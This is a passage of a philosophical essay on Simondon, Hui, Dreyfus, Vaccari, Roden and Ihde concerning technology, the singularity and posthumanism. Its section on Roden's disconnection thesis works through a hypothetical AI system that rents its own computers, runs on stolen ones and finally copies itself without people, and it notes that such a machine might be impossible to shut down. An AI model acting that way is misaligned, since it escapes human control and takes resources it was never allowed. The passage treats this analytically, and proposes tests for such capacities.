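Simondon's claim that open machines need a human organizer is more vulnerable. He compared this person to an orchestra conductor, who sets the tempo but also responds to the musicians. The comparison was reasonable in 1958, because people usually had to interpret one machine's output before another could use it. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023), the philosopher Yuk Hui argues that machines now organize information themselves and that people are wrong to think humans are still at the centre. Hui's one exception is that learning machines still need people to tell them which of their results are right,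 and companies hire cheap labour in developing countries to do this. Even that need is shrinking, since computers can test code by running it and AI agents now carry out long tasks with little human direction.

Part of the claim still holds. Simondon ended his chapter by arguing that, in most cases, physical causes could not have produced concrete machines without living beings to think out a purpose, and people did choose the purposes of today's AI systems. But the makers of Bostrom's paper-clip machine also chose its goal, and choosing a machine's purpose at the start does not keep people involved afterwards.

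### Hui on many technologies instead of one

Hui takes much from Simondon, but he also doubts that all technology develops along a single historical line. In an interview with Anders Dunker, he defined his term "cosmotechnics" as "the unification of the moral order and cosmic order through technical activities". In other words, a culture's techniques put into practice its ideas about how the world is ordered and how people should live in it. Cultures differ in these ideas, so Hui thinks there are many cosmotechnics. He calls this variety "technodiversity".

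Hui, whose father kept a Chinese pharmacy in Hong Kong, usually uses medicine as his example. Traditional Chinese doctors explain illness through yin and yang and a form of energy they cannot show to a sceptic. Hui nevertheless considers their practice an empirical science based on a different theory of knowledge. He does not claim it is better than Western medicine. A cancer patient may need surgery at once, he says, and Chinese medicine can help with recovery afterwards. The example does not establish as much as he wants, because a controlled trial can test whether a herb helps patients whatever theory the doctor holds. His farming example is more convincing. Some farmers spray pesticides, while others rotate their crops or breed insects that eat the pests. Both groups rely on the same biology, but they have developed different techniques and depend on different industries.

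In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, a 2020 interview with the editor Nathan Gardels, Hui opposes the idea that all cultures are converging on "a quintessentially Western singularity". He associates this idea with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. If there is only one line of development, countries can only be ahead or behind, and those behind can choose only how fast to catch up. The historian Joseph Needham asked why China, which led Europe in some sciences before the sixteenth century, did not develop modern science. Hui suggests that China and Europe may have been moving in different directions. He says Chinese thinkers held that the use of tools (qi) should follow the dao, or way, which joins human life to the order of nature.

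Gardels asked what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like today, and remarked that its main results so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and a surveillance state. Hui replied that a better algorithm for China's social credit system would belong to the same single technological culture as everything else. He said the more basic task was to develop a new framework for what the West calls scientific progress, but he did not describe a machine that such a framework might produce. A profile by CCCB Lab, the online magazine of a cultural centre in Barcelona, reports that he wants to diversify modern technology, not go back to what came before it.

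Hui's account of history supports an objection to his view. He told Dunker that European technology, not European ideas, conquered China, and that China began to modernize only after it lost the Opium Wars. If countries have to copy whatever technology makes their rivals stronger, technodiversity will be hard to maintain. Vinge gave much the same reason for thinking that no ban on advanced machines would last. Hui answers that history could have gone otherwise, for example if the Mongols had conquered the whole world. This shows that a single line of development was never necessary, but it doesn't show that countries are likely to leave it now. An intelligence explosion would also need only one line of development to succeed, however many others existed.

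Simondon's work complicates this argument too. He wrote that human needs vary endlessly, but technical designs can converge in only a limited number of directions. A cooling fin, for example, works the same way in Beijing as in Paris. If he is right, cultures may differ a great deal in which machines they want and how they use them, but less in how a good machine of a given kind works.

### Dreyfus, Minsky and the limit of AI

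The best-known philosophical critic of AI was the American Hubert Dreyfus. He began his attacks with *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and continued them in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when most researchers were trying to build intelligence from symbols and explicit rules. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he held that human expertise depends mainly on informal and unconscious processes rather than on manipulating symbols.

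Dreyfus used driving as one of his examples. A learner may follow a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine and may be unable to state any rule. Her skill also governs what she notices, so she attends to a ball rolling into the road and ignores the colour of the parked cars. A programmer could write rules about which facts matter, but the program would then need further rules about when to apply them, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, and so find themselves in situations that already matter to them. He took this idea partly from Heidegger.

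Dreyfus was right that rule-based programs would struggle with common sense and context, but engineers found a way around this by building neural networks, which learn from examples instead of relying on written rules. The Blog of the APA's *What Hegel Has to Teach Us About AI* (2023) observes that Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* now looks like a relic from before deep learning, since its main target was rule-based AI. Dreyfus became more open to neural networks. Sharkey, in *Dreyfus on AI*, thinks he became too open to them and blames this on a mistaken view of human insight.

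Dreyfus's claim that a machine would need a body has held up less well than his claim about rules. Language models have no bodies, yet they cope with ambiguous sentences and unstated context. A defender can say that they borrow bodily experience from the people who wrote their training text. That may be true, but Dreyfus thought the machine itself must have a body and needs.

In *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence*, Hui (2021) revisits Dreyfus's dispute with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky had said there is no generally accepted theory of intelligence and that AI is only one way of modelling it. Hui recasts the dispute as an opposition between mechanism and organism, which in his view shows the limit of Dreyfus's critique.

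Hui explains elsewhere why he thinks this opposition is out of date. A mechanical clock stops when one gear fails, but in the 1940s Norbert Wiener and others developed cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, and engineers built machines that correct their own behaviour. Hui calls this looping "recursivity", and in e-flux's *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* he compares it to a spiral, because each loop differs from the last. If machines already work partly as organisms do, critics can no longer dismiss them by contrasting clockwork with life. Hui told Dunker that once organic thinking has become part of modern technology, it is a fallacy to use that thinking against it.

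Hui therefore looks for the limit of AI in the concept of intelligence. He proposes broadening that concept by asking how diversity in thought, or "noodiversity", relates to technodiversity. He also draws on the Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan, who disputed Kant's claim that humans lack "intellectual intuition", a direct knowledge of things as they are in themselves. Mou argued that Chinese traditions show how people can attain it, especially through moral practice. If Mou is right, defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals omits something important. But Good's argument requires only that a machine design better chips than any human, which it might do without this intuition.

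Two other philosophers question the categories Hui uses. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Machine, organism and language*, adds language as a third model behind AI and traces its influence from the telegraph to language models. Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, a reply to Hui's book *Kant Machine*, argues that Hui uses "recursivity" to cover very different processes. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, which normally stay fixed during ordinary use. What users say may improve a later version, but only if a company trains the model again. Calling all of this self-improvement overlooks the company and its workers.

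Lee also argues that no amount of looping makes a machine autonomous, because it still follows a goal that someone else gave it. Hui agrees at least that a machine cannot attain moral autonomy, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026). But an intelligence explosion does not require autonomy in this sense, because a system could improve AI while following a goal it had not chosen.

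### Vaccari on the singularity as an ideology

The Argentine philosopher Andrés Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, combines Simondon and Hui to attack the idea of the singularity itself. Older substantivists such as Ellul kept technology distinct from nature. In a newer version, which Vaccari calls "neosubstantivism", technology continues nature and takes over the role in human destiny that people once gave to God. He finds it among believers in the singularity, left-wing accelerationists, far-right opponents of humanism and some environmentalists. A clear example is *What Technology Wants* by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who treats the worldwide network of machines as a seventh kingdom of life.

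Vaccari argues that singularity writing mixes three theories of technology that philosophers usually treat as rivals:

- It is substantivist in holding that technology follows its own path.
- It is determinist in holding that technology causes change everywhere else. This makes the entrepreneur who brings a new technology to market seem like the source of history.
- It is instrumentalist in telling customers that they are free individuals who use neutral products for their own purposes.

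Kurzweil also makes technology the means by which humans fulfil their nature and overcome death.

Swer's distinction between single artefacts and large systems makes the mixture less contradictory than it looks. A phone can serve its owner's purposes while the phone industry develops in ways no owner chose. The entrepreneur's role is harder to defend. If technology will arrive whatever anyone does, a founder can at most affect when it arrives and who profits, so someone who calls the singularity inevitable cannot also credit founders for it.

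Vaccari objects to this story on political grounds because it makes markets look natural. He traces the habit to the Physiocrats, eighteenth-century French economists, and to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", which presented the market as a self-regulating machine that governments should leave alone. Michael Rothschild later wrote in *Bionomics* that capitalism was never planned and "just happened", like life on Earth. Kurzweil adds that technology continues evolution, which can make regulating it seem like interfering with nature. Vaccari replies that a few powerful people and companies direct much of what the story presents as spontaneous.

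He uses Simondon to argue that markets can also hold technology back. Simondon complained that car makers had removed the crank for starting the engine by hand and advertised the change as modern, although it left the driver entirely dependent on the battery. The example shows that a commercial novelty isn't always a technical advance. It also shows a weakness in Simondon's habit of judging machines apart from their users, since many drivers may have been glad to lose the crank.

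According to Vaccari, transhumanism changed when Silicon Valley took it up. Earlier transhumanists, including Bostrom, argued that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. The later view, which Vaccari calls the "Transhumanist Synthesis", is that the change is coming anyway, perhaps for a chosen few. Vaccari's account fits some of the movement's public language, but not Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about how to avoid a disaster.

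Vaccari calls the singularity a "megadiscourse", a term he takes from Winner. Like Christianity or Marxism, he argues, it is a story about the whole of history, but it is told without concern for truth and aimed at a limited group of converts rather than at everyone. Its function is to sustain financial, cultural and ideological bubbles. The predicted dates help because they are near enough to offer something to people now alive, but distant enough not to be proved wrong soon.

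This fits awkwardly with Vaccari's opening claim that neosubstantivism has taken over politics across the left, right and centre. He could answer that the singularity is only the Silicon Valley form of neosubstantivism. A more serious problem for his argument is that a belief can serve someone's interests and still be true. Flood insurers, for example, profit when people expect floods, but floods do happen. Vaccari does not test the forecast of a singularity or discuss Good's argument.

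He also writes that the singularity is fast becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. If so, belief in it makes the predicted machines more likely by attracting money and engineers. That would count against calling the singularity inevitable, since the outcome would depend on what people chose to believe and fund, and also against dismissing the forecast as a myth.

### Technology as master and technology as tool

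Vaccari complains that the singularity story makes technology the true subject of history. Mediation theorists make a seemingly opposite complaint, that transhumanists treat technology as a mere means. Both can be right, partly because the critics often have different writers in mind. Kelly says technology has wants of its own, while More calls it a means to a better life. Both complaints can also be right about Kurzweil, who says that technology advances by its own law and that it will let people live as long as they like.

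He can say both things because by "technology" he does not mean any particular machine. Simondon's engine fits neither description. Its designers could not shape it just as they liked, because they did not decide that thin metal would lose heat faster than thick metal. Nor did the fins turn into ribs by themselves, since engineers had to discover the second function and design for it. In the glossary *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, Barthelemy (2012) attributes to Simondon the view that one can condemn only the uses of technology, not technology itself. That sounds like instrumentalism, but Simondon complained that people who think only about uses forget how machines function.

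Vaccari partly repeats the abstraction he criticizes. He lists nanomedicine, brain implants and laboratory-grown meat as products that can be fitted into the singularity story, but he does not examine how any of them works or who makes it. His essay sometimes treats "Silicon Valley" and "capitalism" as forces that act on history, much as Kelly's book treats "technology".

Bostrom's machine, if it existed, would be a subject of history in an ordinary sense, because it would pursue a goal and change the world in doing so. This is a claim about one possible machine, not about technology in general. To refute it, a critic would have to show what in the machine's design or circumstances would prevent it from acting this way.

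## A posthumanist reply about beings that may come after humans

Roden takes seriously the idea of machines that act on purposes of their own, but he does not base it on an intelligence explosion. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, he summarizes his position, speculative posthumanism, as the claim that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. He agrees with singularity writers that technology might produce successors to humanity, but unlike many of them, he sees no reason to expect those successors to be improved people.

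Roden's claim is much weaker than Vinge's forecast of runaway self-improvement. Self-improving machines are one possible route to beings that are no longer human, but the change might also take many lifetimes and involve no increase in intelligence. Roden says nobody knows whether greater-than-human intelligence is possible, and his claim does not depend on the answer.

His main reason for the claim is that natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including humans, and nothing about the present suggests that this has ended. This is better evidence that new forms of life will appear in general than that people will bring them about, since evolution took billions of years and involved no engineers. But a claim about what is possible needs little support, and an opponent would have to show that no technical process could ever produce such beings. Such a modest claim gives no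 idea how likely that result is.

### Alteration instead of enhancement

Roden chose the word "alteration" because it does not imply that the change is for the better. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as health, thinking or emotion, far beyond what anyone can now reach without new technology. Roden accepts that this definition is only mildly value-laden, since a capacity can work better without making its owner's life better. But he objects that it measures posthumans by capacities that humans already have and value.

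To show what the definition misses, *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010) describes imaginary people who give up language. A sentence can usually express what a human believes, such as that Lima is the capital of Peru. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have such beliefs without understanding that they might be mistaken, and that this understanding requires a shared language in which people compare their beliefs. In Roden's scenario, a shared virtual reality replaces language, and its users think together by transforming images. He borrows the idea from the computer scientist Brian MacLennan, who argued that continuously varying images could do some of what grammar does. For example, one image could contain the instructions for transforming any other.

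If Davidson is right, the users of this medium might eventually lose the ability to hold beliefs of the familiar kind. They would also gain a way of thinking for which humans have no concept. "Enhancement" would describe this mix of loss and gain badly, yet the users might differ from present humans more than any healthy genius would. Roden also mentions the Borg in *Star Trek*, a powerful collective whose members can barely think independently. It flourishes by suppressing the abilities that Bostrom hopes to extend.

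Bostrom could fairly reply that he gave his definition in an essay about why he would like to become posthuman, and that leaving out the Borg did no harm there. The definition works less well as a guide to what technology might produce. The publisher's summary of Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life* describes the enhancement debate as projecting a human face onto an empty screen.

### The Wide Human

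Humanity's successors might be AI systems, artificial organisms or uploaded minds, which need not be biological descendants of humans, so Roden replaces biological descent with "wide descent". Something is a wide descendant of humans if it was produced by a technical process that was the work of the "Wide Human" or an earlier wide descendant.

The Wide Human is the network of interdependent people, tools, languages and institutions. Something belongs to it as long as it needs the network to keep functioning and contributes at least a little in return. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and pet pigs all belong to it. Members of *Homo sapiens* do too, and Roden also calls them "narrowly" human.

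Like the defenders of originary technicity, Roden thinks that humans and their techniques developed together. Dairy farming, for instance, favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, so early herders changed their descendants' bodies without intending to. People can multiply very large numbers because they have learned written methods, not because they have an inborn sense of such quantities. Cities and financial markets in turn depend on people, much as an animal depends on its organs.

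Roden's disconnection thesis defines a posthuman as a wide descendant of humans that has stopped belonging to this network because of technical alteration, or that descends from something that has. On this view, being human means belonging to a system rather than having a particular nature, such as a rational one.

Roden models the idea on the view, held by many biologists, that a population becomes a new species when it stops interbreeding with the old one, even if it has lost no essential ingredient. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar had proposed using the same barrier to interbreeding to separate humans from posthumans. Roden thinks this would fail, because laboratories can move genes between species and machines do not reproduce sexually. He therefore asks instead whether a thing can function and reproduce outside the human network.

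### An AI system leaves the network

Suppose a railway company uses an AI system to schedule its trains. The system needs the company's computers and electricity, and it makes the trains run better, so it belongs to the Wide Human, as the toothbrush does. Later it earns money from other customers and rents its own computers. It no longer needs the railway, but it still needs banks, power stations and chip factories. The table shows two further stages and applies Roden's definition to each.

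| What the system does | Needs the network? | Contributes to it? | Posthuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules trains for a railway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earns money and rents its own computers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs on stolen computers and works for nobody | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Mines metals, makes chips and copies itself without people | No | No | Yes |

The example of the stolen computers shows a gap in Roden's definition. A system that contributes nothing fails one of the two conditions for belonging to the Wide Human, so it seems to have left. But Roden also describes disconnection as gaining the capacity to function and reproduce outside the network, and a system that depends on stolen computers cannot do that. The second description fits his purpose better, because few people would call a computer virus posthuman.

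The system does not have to become more intelligent at any stage. A fairly unintelligent machine could disconnect if it had good robots, and a superintelligent machine would still be wide human if it relied on human electricians. Roden noted that the AI systems of his day depended on people to build and maintain them and on human artefacts for power, and this is still true.

Everything the system makes after it has left descends from it, so by the 2013 definition even a screwdriver it made would be posthuman. Roden (2018) avoids this result in *Disconnection at the Limit* by restricting disconnection to agents. The restriction also excludes ruins and discarded phones, which have lost their human function without gaining any purposes of their own.

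But Roden's minimal agent is any system that maintains itself by using its surroundings, which a plant does. If a laboratory altered a crop to survive drought and it spread across a desert, the crop would meet the conditions. Roden elsewhere describes posthumans as "powerful" agents, which would exclude the crop, but then he needs to explain what kind of power counts and how much is enough.

### Evaluating what nobody can yet understand

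Roden thinks people have a duty to consider what their technology may produce, and posthumans could be its most important product. Roden takes an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to follow and break up inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. As the novelist, Stross could simply decide that this was dreadful, but people who met real posthumans might be unable to judge whether these beings' lives were worth living, especially if, as Vinge suggested, the beings had no sense of a continuing self. Most ethical theories depend on whether someone's life goes well or whether she governs it herself, and perhaps neither question applies to such beings.

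People therefore ought to evaluate the posthumans they may create and cannot responsibly ignore them, but they may be unable to evaluate them. Roden calls this the posthuman impasse. In the 2010 paper, Roden applied it to transhumanists in particular, because they justify new technology by appealing to personal freedom and better lives. If their policies helped to produce beings without selves, transhumanists could not use these principles to judge the most important result. A transhumanist who ignored such beings would discount a possible outcome of policies she favours.

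The impasse is limited, because someone who has no idea whether life as a swarm of software agents is good can still see that the destruction of her planet is bad for her and everyone she knows. Roden is right that a world of posthumans without humans might not be worse overall. People's evaluation is therefore incomplete, but it can still count heavily against a project.

Roden first denies that posthumans would be impossible to understand in principle. Such a limit would have to come from a fixed human nature, and he thinks there is no reason to believe in one. The technology that created posthumans might also create intermediaries able to think both in sentences and in the new medium. But nobody can know what posthumans are like until they exist. So if people have an interest in evaluating posthumans, they also have an interest in making that evaluation possible, by creating posthumans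 or becoming posthuman themselves.

Roden has stated this conclusion with varying strength. In 2010 he wrote that people can judge the posthuman only if they are already "becoming just a little posthuman". His examples included testing enhancements, making cybernetic art and exploring possibilities in fiction. Roden (2011) went much further in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*. He argued that anything less than a commitment to engineering posthumans would mean rejecting their value without knowing what it was, and called for "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration". In 2013 he argued more moderately that people have an interest in making or becoming posthumans and that pursuing it is compatible with reasonable caution.

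### Why cyborgs do not settle the matter

Critical posthumanists might reject the impasse. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that people have always built tools into their thinking, as when someone does a long calculation on paper, and so are "natural born cyborgs". Wired brains would continue this practice, so he concludes that there is no reason to believe in a posthuman future. Roden replies that if shared human ways of thinking arose from techniques such as language, new techniques could also remove them. Without a fixed human nature, people cannot rule out posthumans, even though they cannot say in advance what one would be.

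He also thinks critical posthumanists overstate how much cyborgs challenge the idea of a rational person. A woman who reasons with the help of a notebook can still deliberate, make promises and be held to them, so for ordinary purposes it hardly matters whether all her thinking happens inside her skull.

The dispute is partly about words. Herbrechter uses "posthumanism" for a discourse and "the posthuman" for a figure within it, while Roden uses "the posthuman" for a creature that might one day exist. A critic can study the figure's role in present-day politics without having any view about the creature. Clark's conclusion, however, conflicts with Roden's. Roden has the better argument, since people's long history of absorbing new tools does not guarantee that they will absorb the next one.

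### Technology with no one in charge

In the "New Substantivism" chapter of *Posthuman Life*, Roden (2014) revises Ellul's account of technique. Kasper Raus, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes the book's definition of self-augmentation as the tendency of techniques to have "a multiplicative effect on the development of other techniques", in neighbouring or separate fields. For example, companies developed graphics chips for video games, and researchers then found them well suited to training neural networks, a use that games console designers had not planned.

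Ellul thought that this growing system imposed one value, efficiency, wherever it spread. A chapter on him, *The Technological System*, lists counselling, sport and parenting among the fields he believed it had reached. Roden accepts that the system grows but rejects the claim that it imposes a single value. In an article on Ellul, *In and Out of Control*, he argues that a technique can spread only if people can repeat it in many different settings, and that it therefore cannot have one fixed essence. The same graphics chip, for example, can serve a game, a weather forecast or a police camera. Roden concludes that technology may be self-augmenting and uncontrollable without imposing any particular set of values.

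This view fits Roden's claim that the future is open, and it removes the idea of destiny that Vaccari found in singularity writing. But it makes Roden's advice harder to follow, because if nobody controls technical development, nobody can decide that humanity should create posthumans. Raus makes a similar point about the opposite policy, a precautionary ban, which presupposes some control over the process and some idea of which technologies to ban.

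Both points depend on how strictly "uncontrollable" is defined. People often learn to control a technology whose effects they failed to foresee. The engineers who put CFC gases into refrigerators around 1930 did not know that the gases would damage the ozone layer, but governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. Disconnection is dangerous partly because it could prevent people from regaining control in this way. A government may be unable to shut down a machine that, unlike a factory, does not need workers or electricity.

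### Whether anyone would notice

In the worked case, an engineer could look for disconnection by tracing where the system gets its power, chips and repairs. Disconnection would be a matter of degree, as Roden expects, since the system might make its own electricity years before it made its own chips. A hidden capacity to survive without outside supplies would be harder to find. The engineer could test for it by cutting off those supplies, but if the system survived, the test itself might complete the disconnection.

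By 2018 Roden had come to think the difficulty was more fundamental. He describes a "hyperplastic" agent, which can alter its own body in any degree of detail without losing the ability to make further changes. He assumes that mental states depend on physical states but that no one can infer one from the other. Such an agent could not work out what it would believe or want after altering itself. It would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, and humans who relied on those concepts could not interpret it.

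The argument is open to doubt. People cannot identify beliefs by inspecting neurons either, yet they find the concept of belief useful because they learn about beliefs from what others say and do. A hyperplastic agent could try a change on a copy of itself and watch how the copy behaved. The concepts would become useless only if the agent changed too fast for any pattern to last. Roden grants that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like this one, and uses the example mainly to suggest that human ideas of agency are parochial.

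He nevertheless concludes that if there can be agents that nobody could recognize as agents, the disconnection thesis gives no reliable way of telling when a disconnection has happened. He adds that the Wide Human may be just another "reification" of "us", which turns a loose collection into a thing and puts people at its centre. He likewise considers Stiegler's account of technology as a supplement to memory and experience still too human-centred.

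These concessions weaken Roden's earlier way out of the impasse. In 2013 he proposed that people could learn about posthumans by watching them emerge. If observers cannot tell when posthumans have emerged, they do not know when to start watching or what to watch. Roden could keep the plan for recognizable cases, such as the self-supplying AI system, and admit that it fails for stranger ones. This would be sensible, but the impasse would remain for the stranger beings, which gave rise to it in the first place.

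Disconnection may also be the wrong thing to look for. In *The King of Weird Futures*, Rick Searle doubts that something outside the Wide Human would be stranger than what might develop within it. He argues that isolation on an island lets a species drift away from its relatives, but technology now develops everywhere at once, and the network has far more resources than any breakaway group. The hive mind in Danaher's IEET commentary supports Searle's point. If everyone alive joined such a collective and kept the power stations running, nothing would have disconnected, so its members would still be human under Roden's definition. Biologists face the same problem when a whole population changes without splitting.

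### Metaphysics and machines

Roden gives technology a larger role than most of the writers he discusses. In his account, it helped make humans what they are and may produce beings whose values nobody chose beforehand. He also insists that only a working prototype can prove that an untried technology is feasible, so he leaves much more open than Kurzweil, who claims to know where evolution is going.

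Roden hardly discusses the machines themselves. He says that technologies with almost nothing in common could cause a disconnection, so his definition doesn't depend on how any of them works. His most vivid examples come from television and novels. This is acceptable for a claim about what is possible, because he isn't predicting anything that depends on a particular design.

Roden adopts what the philosopher Manuel DeLanda calls a "flat ontology", in which only individuals exist, including cells, species and cities, with no essences over and above them. His definition does not depend on this metaphysics, and he points out that someone who believes in a human essence could still accept the disconnection thesis.

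The ontology matters more to Roden's ethics, and weakens it more. In 2011 Roden argued that a flat ontology implies that nobody could anticipate disconnections without running simulations powerful enough to set off a singularity themselves. But whether people can predict what a technology will do depends on the technology, so a theory of what exists cannot settle the question for all technologies. For example, in 1940, five years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. They also warned that the bomb's radiation would go on killing people for days.

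Roden offers a historical example on the other side. Nineteenth-century logicians such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege laid the foundations of programming languages, and no forecaster of their time could have foreseen the effect on the world. This is a fair example, but it concerns the distant results of abstract research. If an AI system might come to supply itself, developers can test much earlier whether it can copy itself to another computer or obtain money without permission. Such tests could show that the system was becoming harder to stop, though they would not reveal what its life was like.

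### Creating posthumans in order to understand them

An interest in understanding something is a reason to study it, and sometimes to create it, but other reasons can easily outweigh it. Virologists have an interest in knowing how a new virus would spread through a city, but this does not entitle them to release one. Even if people have an interest in making or becoming posthumans, as Roden concluded in 2013, they could still have a much stronger interest in not doing so.

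People wanted to evaluate posthumans before deciding whether to create them, but on Roden's account they can finish the evaluation only afterward. Roden notes that an event nobody could predict the first time may become predictable once someone has seen it, so what people learn might guide a second disconnection. But that is little help if the first disconnection cannot be undone. Becoming posthuman oneself does not solve the problem, because the changed person would judge by changed standards, like the patient in the earlier example who lost her ambition and approved of the result.

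Roden's answer to the demand for precaution is strongest against the demand's most extreme form, a rule forbidding every action with uncertain long-term effects. Such a rule would forbid giving up a technology as well as developing it. Roden therefore prefers a rule that requires some evidence of harm before anyone intervenes, and argues that this evidence will not exist until a technology is close to causing a disconnection. That argument supports approaching the threshold carefully and looking for evidence, but it does not justify crossing it. Roden was also wrong to claim in 2011 that speculative posthumanism rules out knowledge of the worst case. He himself lists the rapid extinction of all humans among the possible outcomes, and people can know that this would be terrible for them without knowing anything about posthuman experience.

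The interests of the posthumans themselves should be considered too. Searle argues that humanity has made moral progress and should use what it has learned when deciding which posthumans to permit, much as a parent learns from their own difficult childhood. In particular, he thinks posthumans should suffer less than people do. He fears that they are most likely to come from military or corporate competition, because that is where the money is, and complains that Roden offers no guidance on dangers that could destroy both humans and posthumans. Raus adds that a posthuman could be an agent without being a moral agent. It might reason better than any human about what to do and still lack the emotions and motives that lead people to treat one another decently.

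It is also unclear who would make the decision. In the 2018 paper, Roden says that no state could settle the matter through ordinary politics, because becoming posthuman would change who counts as a participant, and any choice of voters would prejudge the result. But the present population is not an arbitrary choice, because these are the people who would bear the risk, and most of them have never been asked.

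The 2010 version of Roden's advice avoids many of these objections. Someone who tries a temporary enhancement, or thinks in a new medium but can return to speech, learns something about unfamiliar minds while she and others can still act on what she learns. These small steps cannot show what a fully disconnected being would be like, and a series of them might take people further than they intended. But they do not require anyone to create an independent and possibly hostile agent to find out whether doing so was a mistake.

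## Case histories of machines and forecasts, and the dispute between Ihde and More

Roden took his most vivid examples from novels and television, while Ihde used several real machines to argue against transhumanism in a 2008 essay for the online magazine *The Global Spiral*. The essay appeared in a special issue by six critics, including Peters, who had all taken part in a project funded by the Templeton Foundation. Ten transhumanists answered in a second special issue, according to IEET's *Global Spiral Publishes Ten Defenses of Transhumanism* (2009). More replied to Ihde, and Michael LaTorra, a Zen priest who taught English in New Mexico, replied to Andrew Pickering, a sociologist and historian of science.

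In *Of Which Human Are We Post?* (Metanexus), Ihde followed Francis Bacon, who warned seventeenth-century scientists against four "idols", or habits of mind that lead people into error. Ihde named four new ones: Paradise, Intelligent Design, the Cyborg and Prediction. He used case histories to argue that people who expect a posthuman future forget what machines are made of, what they cost and how often people use them in unplanned ways.

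More complained that Ihde was attacking transhumanists who barely exist. Ihde named only Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, and cited no work by any of them. Blackford, in *Pickering on "transhumanism"* (2008), had already made a similar complaint about the whole issue, having found no clear and plausible account of transhumanism in the five articles he had read. The complaint is fair, because a reader of Ihde's essay cannot check whether anyone holds the views he criticizes. But it doesn't make Ihde's cases irrelevant, since a forecaster he never read could still be making the mistakes he describes.

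### Nuclear power and the idol of Paradise

Ihde thinks people have always wanted much the same powers and that only the imagined means have changed. The cape of invisibility became an electronic shield, and the flying carpet became a starship. In his view, people who want a technology without drawbacks are still thinking of magic. His main case is the promise of almost free, unlimited nuclear electricity. Those who promised it left out the cost of backup safety systems, security, and storing waste for hundreds of thousands of years. Ihde does not oppose nuclear power and grants that careful planning and new technology might make it less dangerous.

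More replies that the promise came from Lewis Strauss, an enthusiast for nuclear fission who was not a transhumanist. He says transhumanists seek continual improvement rather than paradise, and he coined the word "extropia" for a goal that people approach but never reach. He also points to the many transhumanist papers on runaway nanotechnology and dangerous AI, and even thinks the emphasis on risk has gone too far. He allows that some believers in the singularity may be prone to magical thinking, because they expect superhuman intelligence to transform the world almost instantly, though he says they too are acutely aware of the dangers. This possible exception covers the people who expect a very fast intelligence explosion.

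More's test for fantasy is too lenient. He counts an imagined technology as fantasy only if it ignores the known laws of physics. Very cheap nuclear electricity would have passed that test, but it never arrived because safe reactors are expensive to build and run. The two reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, for example, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Forecasts of a fast takeoff should also be checked for practical obstacles, since robots that can build a chip factory in a week may be a long way off even if physics permits them.

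Ihde also sees a contradiction in wanting a power that only a device can give while wanting the device to disappear, so that the power is one's own. More answers with the example of a vaccine, which comes from outside the body and then changes its defences. This example removes the contradiction but not the trade-offs, since vaccines can have side effects and their protection can fade.

### Flight and the dance of agency

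Ihde uses the phrase "idol of Intelligent Design" for overestimating how well people can plan a machine in advance. Leonardo da Vinci copied the curve of birds' wings, which helps to produce lift, into his drawings of flying machines, but none of them could have flown. An admirer later built a working hang-glider based on Leonardo's designs, but when Ihde examined its design, he found a series of changes that Leonardo had known nothing about. The Wright brothers succeeded in 1903 after abandoning the bird as a model. They combined modified bicycle parts and light, strong materials with controls for fixed wings, a small petrol engine and a propeller. Muscle-powered flight, an older ambition, was achieved more clumsily. In 1979 a highly trained cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Albatross* across the English Channel, and he needed ideal conditions to do it.

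Ihde describes this history with Pickering's phrase "dance of agency". People try a design, the material does something unexpected, and they change the design or even the goal before trying again. "Agency" here means that the designer does not decide what a wing does in the air, not that the wing has intentions.

More agrees that overconfidence in design is a problem, but he asks which transhumanists are guilty of it, and whether the Wrights were arrogant to believe they could fly. The history of flight partly supports both Ihde and More. Nobody in Leonardo's time could have drawn the aeroplane of 1903, yet people did eventually fly, by a route the early dreamers had not imagined. Surprises of this kind need not undermine an argument like Vinge's, which does not depend on any single route, but they are much more likely to undermine a predicted date. About four centuries separate Leonardo's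 drawings from the Wrights' flight, and nobody could have worked out from the drawings how long the wait would be.

Like Simondon's account of engines, the dance of agency suggests that Good's machine would have to learn partly from trials. Pickering's theory does not require that a human learn from those trials or stay involved. In *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics* (Metanexus), he recalls that the British cyberneticians Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask imagined a factory run by a pond or by electrochemical threads. A human manager would reinforce the moves he approved of until the system performed well enough, and could then leave it in charge.

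### Pickering on uploading, and LaTorra's reply

Pickering used the same theory to criticize the hope of living forever by uploading one's mind to a computer. He argued that this hope treats conscious reasoning as the essence of a human being and everything else, including the body and the unconscious, as waste. He traced that picture to the Enlightenment and feared that biotechnology and AI would make it permanently true, which he called a "freezing and narrowing" of the human form. He also thought uploading would not work as intended, because different material surroundings bring out different selves, and the uploaded person would probably become someone very unlike the original. He complained that Christian critics of transhumanism, too, assume they already know what a human being is.

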